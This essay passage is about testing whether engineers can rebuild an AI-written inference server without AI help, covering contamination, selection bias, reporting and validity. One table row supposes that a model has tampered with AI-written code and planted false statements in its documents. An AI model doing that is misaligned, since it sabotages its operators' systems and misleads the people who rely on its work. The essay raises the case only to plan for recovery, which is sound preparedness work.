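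Gibberish may run on much longer than real answers, which changes how the server has to group requests, so the organiser should set the lengths artificially. Some faults may appear only with the real weights, for example when a number is too large for the 8-bit format. If the final check fails for such a reason, the organiser can tell the team which numbers were wrong and let it try again without access to the real model.

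### Limiting contamination

Contamination is AI help reaching people who are supposed to work without it. Paskov and colleagues use the word only for direct use of a forbidden tool, and call help that arrives through other people "spillover". One of their interviewees expects much more cheating in AI studies than in drug trials, because a patient in the control group probably can't get hold of the drug. The risk is greater in longer and more realistic studies, and a rebuild test has to be both long and realistic.

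The interviewees suggested several countermeasures. Most of them, such as restricted laptops, network blocks, monitoring and separate workspaces, also appear in the biology trial and would work for a rebuild. If the company runs a second team with AI help, it should keep the two teams apart, or at least tell them not to discuss the work with each other.

Removing people who break the rules is harder to copy in a rebuild test. Hong and colleagues could drop four people from their analysis because everyone worked alone. If an engineer on a rebuild team asks a model how to manage memory, sending her home doesn't take her code out of the server or make her colleagues forget the explanation she shared.

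Some interviewees proposed an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This should suit a company that mainly wants an accurate result. Announcing the amnesty at the start would be unwise, since it might tempt participants to break the rules.

People with nothing at stake may not try as hard as they would in an emergency, but Paskov and colleagues note that strong incentives also give a control group a reason to cheat. Engineers who expect to lose their bonuses if the test fails have a strong reason to consult a model. The company could instead pay them for their time and for keeping complete records, whether or not the server works.

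### Who agrees to work without AI

Finding people to take the test may be harder than watching them during it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described how difficulty finding participants undermined its second study of AI and programming speed. The study began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

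Many developers didn't want to risk having to work without AI. More refused to take part than before, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of those tasks. Pay had fallen from $150 an hour in METR's first study to $50, which probably contributed, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

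In METR's raw estimates, AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from the study.

A company that asks for volunteers for a rebuild test can expect the same kind of selection. Volunteers will tend to be the engineers who least mind working without AI, and they may well be better at it than their colleagues. If so, the test would make the company look better prepared than it is. Engineers can't hold back tasks, since everyone rebuilds the same server, but they have to give up AI for the whole test, not just half their tasks. METR warns that assigning people to work entirely with or entirely without AI makes selection among developers worse.

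The company should therefore choose the team at random from the people it would call on in a real emergency, and make the test part of their job. METR is considering shorter, more intense experiments with better pay, which might also help. Three months without AI is a lot to ask, but an engineer might agree to two weeks on one component.

Some people will still decline, and the company can calculate how much that could change the result. Suppose it asks 20 engineers to write a kernel without AI. Twelve agree and nine succeed, a rate of 75%. The rate for all 20 would be 45% if the eight who declined would all have failed, and 85% if they would all have succeeded. The company can therefore report that between 45% and 85% of the engineers it asked could do the task. That range is less impressive than 75%, but it doesn't rely on a guess about those who declined.

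Someone who declines to work without AI may still be able to, so not every refusal should be counted as inability. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. People who prefer Uber can usually still walk, and an engineer who hates working without AI might do it well if every model were down. METR's account also doesn't establish whether the developer who finished none of the no-AI tasks couldn't do them or just didn't want to.

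Unwilling engineers may need only a good reason or better pay, but unable ones need training, and an emergency would make their difficulty worse. The company can learn more about which problem it has by offering a short paid exercise on a fixed task to those who decline. It should also look at how unfinished work ended. An engineer who spent four days on a kernel without getting the right numbers out of it has probably reached the limit of what she can do, at least in that time. One who opened the file twice and went back to other work has shown very little about her ability.

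Even willing engineers may know less about the old server than the company assumes. In the experiment by Bergh and colleagues, students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the programs, compared with 69% for the no-AI group, but they remembered less. They scored 41% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 53% for the no-AI group, and the gap was about the same two days later. Straight after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT group accurately recalled a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. These were beginners with half-hour tasks, so the numbers won't carry over to professionals, but they do suggest that an engineer's name on a file is weak evidence that she knows what is in it. The company should ask how each engineer worked on the old server as well as which parts she worked on.

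### What a breach does to the result

If AI help reaches some of the people in a no-AI group, the group's success rate moves towards that of people with AI. Let *p*₀ be the chance of success without AI, *p*₁ the chance with it, and *c* the share of the no-AI group that gets help. Then

observed success = *p*₀ + *c*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The table uses invented values of 0.30 for *p*₀ and 0.70 for *p*₁. The last column is the difference between people with AI and the contaminated group, which a researcher would mistake for the full benefit of AI.

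| Share of the no-AI group that gets help | Observed success | Apparent benefit of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

A breach rate of 5%, close to what participants in the biology trial's control arm admitted, has little effect. At 35%, the group appears almost 50% better than it is. A researcher who knows *c* and *p*₁ can correct for this by solving the formula for *p*₀, but people who break the rules have a reason to hide it, which would make the reported *c* too low.

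The formula assumes that people who break the rules gain as much as people with unrestricted access. They probably gain less if they only ask AI a question or two. The formula also assumes that rule-breakers are typical of the group, but people who are stuck have the strongest motive to cheat. Suppose everyone who would succeed without AI would also succeed with it. In a group of 100, 40 of the 70 people who would fail without AI would then succeed with it, or about 57%. If all 35 rule-breakers come from those 70, about 20 of them succeed because of AI, and the observed rate is 0.50 instead of 0.44.

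A rebuild test with one team has only one result, so a single breach can change it completely, whereas a few breaches in a large trial change the average only a little. For example, if the team has been stuck on one fault for three weeks and one engineer gets the answer from a model, the whole team then has it.

The risk also grows with the size of the team. If each of six engineers has a 5% chance of consulting a model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Suppose that a clean team passes 30% of the time and that one breach is enough to raise this to 70%, which is a pessimistic assumption. Out of 1,000 such tests, about 265 would have a breach, and 185 of those teams would pass. Of the other 735 teams, about 220 would pass. About 46% of all passes would therefore come from teams that had help.

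A company that ran all 1,000 tests could use the formula to correct the average, but a company that runs only one has no average to correct and needs to know whether this particular team had help. The logs therefore matter far more than they do in a trial. If they show a breach, the organiser should record what the engineer asked, when she asked it and which code she or anyone else changed afterwards. If the breach concerned a single component, a new engineer who hasn't seen the answer can rebuild it, but if it concerned the design of the whole server, the company probably needs a new team.

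### What a test report must state

There is no reporting standard for rebuild tests, but one for AI evaluations offers a starting point. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. When a developer compares a model with people, the checklist covers who the people were, how they were recruited, how well they did, how their test differed from the model's, and how the developer got them to perform at their best. A rebuild test also requires blocking or monitoring AI use, but the summary checklist has no separate item for this.

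A report on a rebuild test should state:

- which machines, phones and networks the team used, and whether anyone worked on the rebuild elsewhere
- which documents, websites and search tools the team could use, with their dates, and whether it could post questions or only read
- who outside the team answered its questions, and every hint they gave
- how the organiser blocked models on the devices, on the network and inside editors and search pages, and what happened when someone tried to get around the blocks before the test
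- which models ran anyway, including the rebuilt server itself, and what the team could send them
- what the organiser logged, which working hours the logs cover, and who read them
- every known breach and the code it affected, along with the number of people who didn't answer questions about their AI use
- how the company chose the team, what it paid, how many people declined or left, and the reasons they gave
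- how much each member had worked on the old server, how much of that work AI did, and when she last did similar work without AI

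## What passing or failing each version shows

A full rebuild test could take months, so a company that has run one version will want to know what the result implies about the others. If the invented team rebuilds its server in the strict version, without any AI-produced tools or documents, it should also pass the models-off version, because it could do the same work again and ignore the extra tools and documents. The same reasoning applies whenever one version allows everything that another allows. A pass in the strict version therefore predicts a pass in the other three, and a failure in the models-off version predicts a failure in the other three.

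### When one result predicts another

The tool-permitted and documentation-permitted versions each allow something the other forbids, so this argument doesn't rank them. Engineers who write fast kernels but have never worked on the server might pass only with the documents, while the server's designers, if they had never written a kernel, might pass only with the tools.

Four versions give 16 possible combinations of passes and failures, but only six fit the ordering. The team can fail everything, pass only models-off, pass models-off and one of the two mixed versions, pass everything except the strict version, or pass all four. Any other combination, such as passing the strict version but failing models-off, means that luck played a part or one of the argument's assumptions was false.

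The argument assumes that both versions have the same target. A company might run the strict version with a speed target low enough to reach with the old tools, then run the models-off version with today's speed as the target. The team would have more help in the models-off version but a harder job, so it could easily pass the strict version and fail the models-off one.

It also assumes that both tests use the same people with the same knowledge. The strict team might pass only because two of its engineers had written an earlier server by hand, and those two might retire before the company runs the models-off version. Even if the team's members stay the same, their knowledge changes as they learn from one rebuild and forget things before the next.

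The last assumption is that the extra materials do no harm. It fails if a document misleads the team, as the false advice about a cancelled request's memory would.

People don't always ignore unhelpful material, even when they can. In METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they were allowed, but not required, to use AI tools. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's later view that AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, though METR has only very weak evidence of how much. The trial also concerned live assistance, which every version of the rebuild test bans, but it is still a good reason to suspect that optional help can slow people down.

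An organiser can guard against most of these exceptions by fixing the target and the team, and by checking after a failure whether a document misled anyone. With those precautions, a company that expects to do badly should start with models-off, which doesn't require finding out who wrote which file. A failure may make the other three versions unnecessary for now, but a pass doesn't show whether the company would pass them.

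### Matching the version to the emergency

The ordering helps a company decide which version to run first, but the reference situation determines which result it needs.

| What has happened | Version to run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI services are down, or the supplier has withdrawn them | Models-off | The files that the models left behind still work, and nobody has a reason to distrust them |
| An attacker or a model has tampered with AI-written code | Strict, or documentation-permitted if the company still trusts the documents | Whoever altered the code may have planted false statements in the documents too |
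| The company has lost its AI-written code but kept the documents | Documentation-permitted | The team must write the code again but can read how the old code worked |
| The documents are missing or wrong, but the tools still work | Tool-permitted | The team can compile and run programs but must work out the design for itself |

Some of these matches are only approximate. A fire that destroyed the company's repository would not destroy the AI-written compilers and libraries that anyone can download, but the documentation-permitted version bans those too. A company preparing for a fire should allow the public tools and report them as an exception. The full ban makes more sense if the company can't use any AI-written code, perhaps because of a legal dispute over who owns it.

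Wrong documents also differ from missing ones because engineers in a real emergency might follow them without knowing they were wrong. The tool-permitted version represents a later stage, when somebody has found the errors and thrown the documents out. To rehearse the earlier stage, an organiser would have to leave the documents in place with some errors.

If a supplier withdraws its models for good, passing the models-off version shows only that a team could manage the first rebuild. With no model to update them, the tools and documents would become outdated, and a team that could rebuild the server this year might not be able to adapt it to new GPUs in three years.

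### What a result supports

For each version, the table gives a conclusion that a pass or a failure supports and a tempting one that it doesn't.

| Version | A pass supports | A pass does not support | A failure supports | A failure does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models-off | The team can restore the server in an outage if the files survive | The engineers understand the server's design | What the models left behind is not enough for this team in the time allowed | A running model would have got the team through |
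| Tool-permitted | The engineers can work out the design without AI-written explanations | They could repair or replace the tools | The team can't yet work without AI-written explanations | The team would fail in an outage that left the documents in place |
| Documentation-permitted | The team can write new code from the documents it has | The engineers knew the design beforehand | The documents don't make up for the missing code and tools | The documents are inaccurate |
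| Strict | The team can replace everything AI-made above the declared boundary | It could match the speed of the company's current system | The company shouldn't count on this team to replace everything its models wrote | The engineers don't understand the server |

Failures are harder to interpret than passes. A pass shows that the team's knowledge and materials were enough, at least on that occasion. A failure could be due to the missing materials, the engineers, the target, the deadline or a single bug that took six weeks to find. So a models-off failure doesn't establish that the team needed a model, because the target may have been out of reach for anyone, with or without AI.

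A single pass is also weak evidence of reliability. A company that tests a team only once could easily mistake one that succeeds half the time for one that nearly always succeeds.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a standard sentence for reporting a trial that helps keep the conclusion within the evidence. It has slots for the people and task, the effect, the comparison and the period, and it ends with a statement that broader claims need more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the sentence probably goes beyond the study.

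A hypothetical report on a rebuild might read, "Six engineers who had maintained the server rebuilt it on H100s in 45 days, using the AI-written tools on our list of 1 March 2027 and no AI-written documents." No rebuild test could establish the broader claim that "our engineers don't depend on AI," which specifies no task, materials or period.

### Four rebuild times

A rebuild time says more than a pass or a failure. Suppose that four equally able teams each rebuild the same server under a different version, with these invented results:

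| | With AI-written documents | Without AI-written documents |
|---|---|---|
| With AI-produced tools and code | 20 days (models-off) | 45 days (tool-permitted) |
| Without AI-produced tools or code | 60 days (documentation-permitted) | 150 days (strict) |

Three of the teams pass with a 90-day limit and only two with a 50-day limit, even though nothing about the engineers has changed.

Losing the documents adds 25 days if the team still has the tools (45 − 20) and 90 days if it doesn't (150 − 60). Losing the tools adds 40 days if the team still has the documents (60 − 20) and 105 if it doesn't (150 − 45). The effect of each loss depends on whether the other has happened too, which statisticians call an interaction. The strict rebuild takes 150 days, 65 more than the 85 (20 + 25 + 40) it would take if the two effects simply added up.

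This is probably because a working tool makes some explanations unnecessary. An engineer with a matrix library can call it without knowing how it divides work among the GPU's processors. If she has to write the library herself, she needs to know that, and a missing document can delay her by weeks.

The 65-day interaction is less remarkable when the effects are compared as proportions. Losing the documents multiplies the time by 2.25 when the tools remain, and losing the tools multiplies it by 3 when the documents remain. Together, these factors predict 20 × 2.25 × 3 = 135 days for the strict rebuild, 15 fewer than the 150 it took. Most of the interaction could therefore arise because the team has about three times as much to do without the tools, and each piece takes more than twice as long without the documents. A company with a deadline should still plan in days, because its customers have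 to wait the full 150.

If the company had run only the two extreme versions, it would know that AI-produced materials saved 130 days, but not how to divide the saving between tools and documents. All four times together help it decide where to spend money. The strict version allows human-written documents, so if people wrote a set as good as the AI-written one, the strict time might fall from 150 days to about 60. Human-written replacements for the tools might instead cut it to about 45, but would probably cost far more than the documents.

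### Why one team can't fill the grid

Having one team do all four rebuilds would be cheaper, but the engineers would learn from each one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls this threat to a trial "testing effects" and gives the example of people who score better on a coding test because they have taken it before. The effect would be larger in a rebuild test, because the solution to the first rebuild is also the solution to the second.

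The next table shows what could happen if each completed rebuild cut the time for the next by 20%, an invented figure that is probably too low. In the third column, one team works down the list from models-off to strict, and in the fourth it works in the reverse order.

| Version | Four fresh teams | One team, models-off first | One team, strict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models-off | 20 | 20 | 10.2 |
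| Tool-permitted | 45 | 36 | 28.8 |
| Documentation-permitted | 60 | 38.4 | 48 |
| Strict | 150 | 76.8 | 150 |
| Interaction | 65 | 22.4 | 83.4 |

Changing only the order of the tests changes the interaction from about 22 days to about 83. Starting with models-off has another disadvantage, because the engineers read the documents during the first rebuild and can't forget them before the strict one.

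Four fresh teams avoid this problem but will never be equally able. Suppose luck and talent give each team's time a standard deviation of 20 days, so about two-thirds of teams would fall within 20 days of the average. The interaction combines all four times, so its standard deviation is twice as large, at 40 days. Even if the true interaction were zero, a company would measure one of 65 days or more about one time in twenty. One team for each version is enough to reveal a very large difference, such as the one between 20 days and 150, but it gives only weak evidence about the interaction.

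A better design splits the server into four components of similar difficulty. Four teams each rebuild all four components, using a different version for each, on a schedule where each component is rebuilt once under each version. Differences between teams and between components then largely cancel out. The order of the versions should also vary, because the engineers will still get better at rebuilding in general. A team that is allowed documents should receive only those for the component it is working on. The total effort is about the same as for four full rebuilds.

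### Airline pilots without their automation

Aviation researchers have taken automation away from people in steps. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. In a NASA simulator, each pilot first followed a programmed route with the autopilot on. Next, the pilot steered by hand but could follow the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Then the pilot flew without the flight director, using only the basic instruments.

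In other flights, the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and a printed chart instead of the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice, much as a rebuild test allows no live assistance.

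The pilots could still steer by hand, although only two of the 16 said that they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. With both off, the group strayed from one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. They missed five of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with one of 48 on autopilot. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the level of automation and the pilots' errors during the arrival or the approach.

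Navigation went much worse. Fifteen of the 16 pilots could tune a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart but failed to descend to it. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

The faults produced a similar pattern. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong when the altimeter began to lag, but 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who hadn't compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit.

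Casner and colleagues removed cockpit aids separately and found that pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight than steering. If they had only compared full automation with none, they would have found that pilots flew worse without it, and an airline might have responded with more steering practice. An AI company could make the same mistake after a strict test if it had its engineers practise writing kernels when they had lost their grasp of the overall design. The tool-permitted and documentation-permitted versions would help the company tell these two problems apart.

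Other studies found more problems with steering. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand on basic instruments. They concluded that automation erodes fine control and that recent practice predicts performance better than total experience. So the skills that Casner and colleagues found mostly intact may fade more than their small sample suggests. The case for removing aids in steps doesn't depend on which skill fades faster.

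About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The more often a pilot's mind wandered from the flight, the more navigation errors the pilot made (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation between pilots). This doesn't establish that inattention caused the errors, but it is a reason to expect that engineers who follow what their agents are doing will cope better in a rebuild than engineers who only merge the results.

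### Hard or easy for the wrong reason

In psychology, a test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. A test has construct validity, roughly, if the evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of that ability. Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same result can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

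A test can be too hard for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers get low scores even when they know the subject well. A test can also be too easy for an unrelated reason, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece.

If the test is meant to measure understanding of the server, the strict version can be too hard for reasons unrelated to that understanding. An engineer may know exactly how the server should group requests and still fail because she has never used a 2022 toolkit, or because the toolkit doesn't support the company's GPUs.

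*Testing Writing on Computers* (Russell and Haney, 1997) describes a similar problem at a school in Worcester, Massachusetts. Between autumn 1993 and spring 1994, the share of satisfactory answers to one writing task fell from 71% to 41%, although the school had made writing a priority. The teachers suspected that pupils had got used to writing on computers, while the test still required handwriting. The next year, Russell and Haney randomly assigned pupils to take a writing test on a computer or by hand. Multiple-choice scores hardly differed. But among pupils used to computers, 67% succeeded at the writing test on a computer and only 30% by hand, so taking the computer away had made them look like much worse writers than they were.

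A follow-up study, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Low-tech tests shortchange high-tech students*, found the opposite effect for pupils with poor typing skills, who did worse on the computer. Similarly, an engineer who has never used the company's AI-written debugger could be slowed down by it in the tool-permitted version, which is another exception to the ordering argument.

The models-off version has the opposite weakness as a test of understanding, because an engineer can take answers from the design documents without understanding them.

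Each result is valid for some uses. Messick notes that if the real task requires both reading and subject knowledge, a test of both is a valid predictor of performance. Likewise, unfamiliar old tools belong in a rehearsal for a loss of trust, and AI-written documents belong in one for an outage. The 150-day strict rebuild could accurately forecast the company's recovery even if it is a poor measure of what its engineers know.

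A company that wants to measure understanding can reduce both errors. Before a strict test, the engineers could spend two weeks using the old tools on an unrelated program, so that unfamiliarity hinders them less during the rebuild. In a models-off test, the organiser could change one requirement assumed in the documents, for example by asking for a server that lets urgent requests interrupt others. The engineers would then have to adapt the documented design, which is difficult without understanding it. Messick also suggests asking people how they reached their answers, which an organiser could do after either test.

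A test can also be faulty because it covers too little, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Rebuilding one server that reproduces recorded answers shows very little about whether the team could rebuild the training code or keep the server running for a year.

### When the baseline drifts

Even a well-designed test can get easier each year, as the tools and documents do more of the work. Eventually, "rebuilt without AI help" could mean little more than that someone followed an AI-written manual with the models switched off. Banning tools that do the server's own jobs slows this change but can't stop it, because everything around the server can still improve. A strict test with a fixed cut-off date avoids the problem, but it falls further behind the company's real hardware over time.

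The usual answer is for each report to fix and date its list of permitted materials, with version numbers. A claim about the list of 1 March 2027 then stays true whatever the agents write later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly advises readers to treat a single trial as evidence about "a specific configuration", not about AI in general. By comparing two dated lists, a reader can at least see that a faster time in 2029 came with more help.

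A dated list shows the drift but doesn't correct for it, so the objection still partly holds. It holds for the word "unassisted", which no report should use without saying what tools and documents the team had. It is much weaker when the test is a rehearsal for an outage. The tools and documents of 2029 would still be available during an outage in 2029, so a test that year should allow them. A fixed list from an earlier year would make the company look less prepared than it was.

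Drift is most harmful when a company wants to know whether its engineers are losing skills, because better materials can hide the loss. The company can check for this by reusing an old list of materials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team takes 20 days in the models-off version in 2027. In 2029, one team takes 12 days with the current materials, and a comparable team takes 30 days with the 2027 list. The newer materials then saved 18 days, which hid the fact that the 2029 engineers were 10 days slower than the 2027 engineers with the same help.

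Those 10 days may exaggerate the loss of skill, because the engineers of 2029 probably spent some of them on tools they no longer use. This error grows as the list ages, and eventually the tools on it won't run on any GPU the company still has. Before that happens, the company should adopt a new list and test comparable teams with both lists in the same year. It can then link the two series of results, as statisticians do with a price index when they replace the basket of goods.
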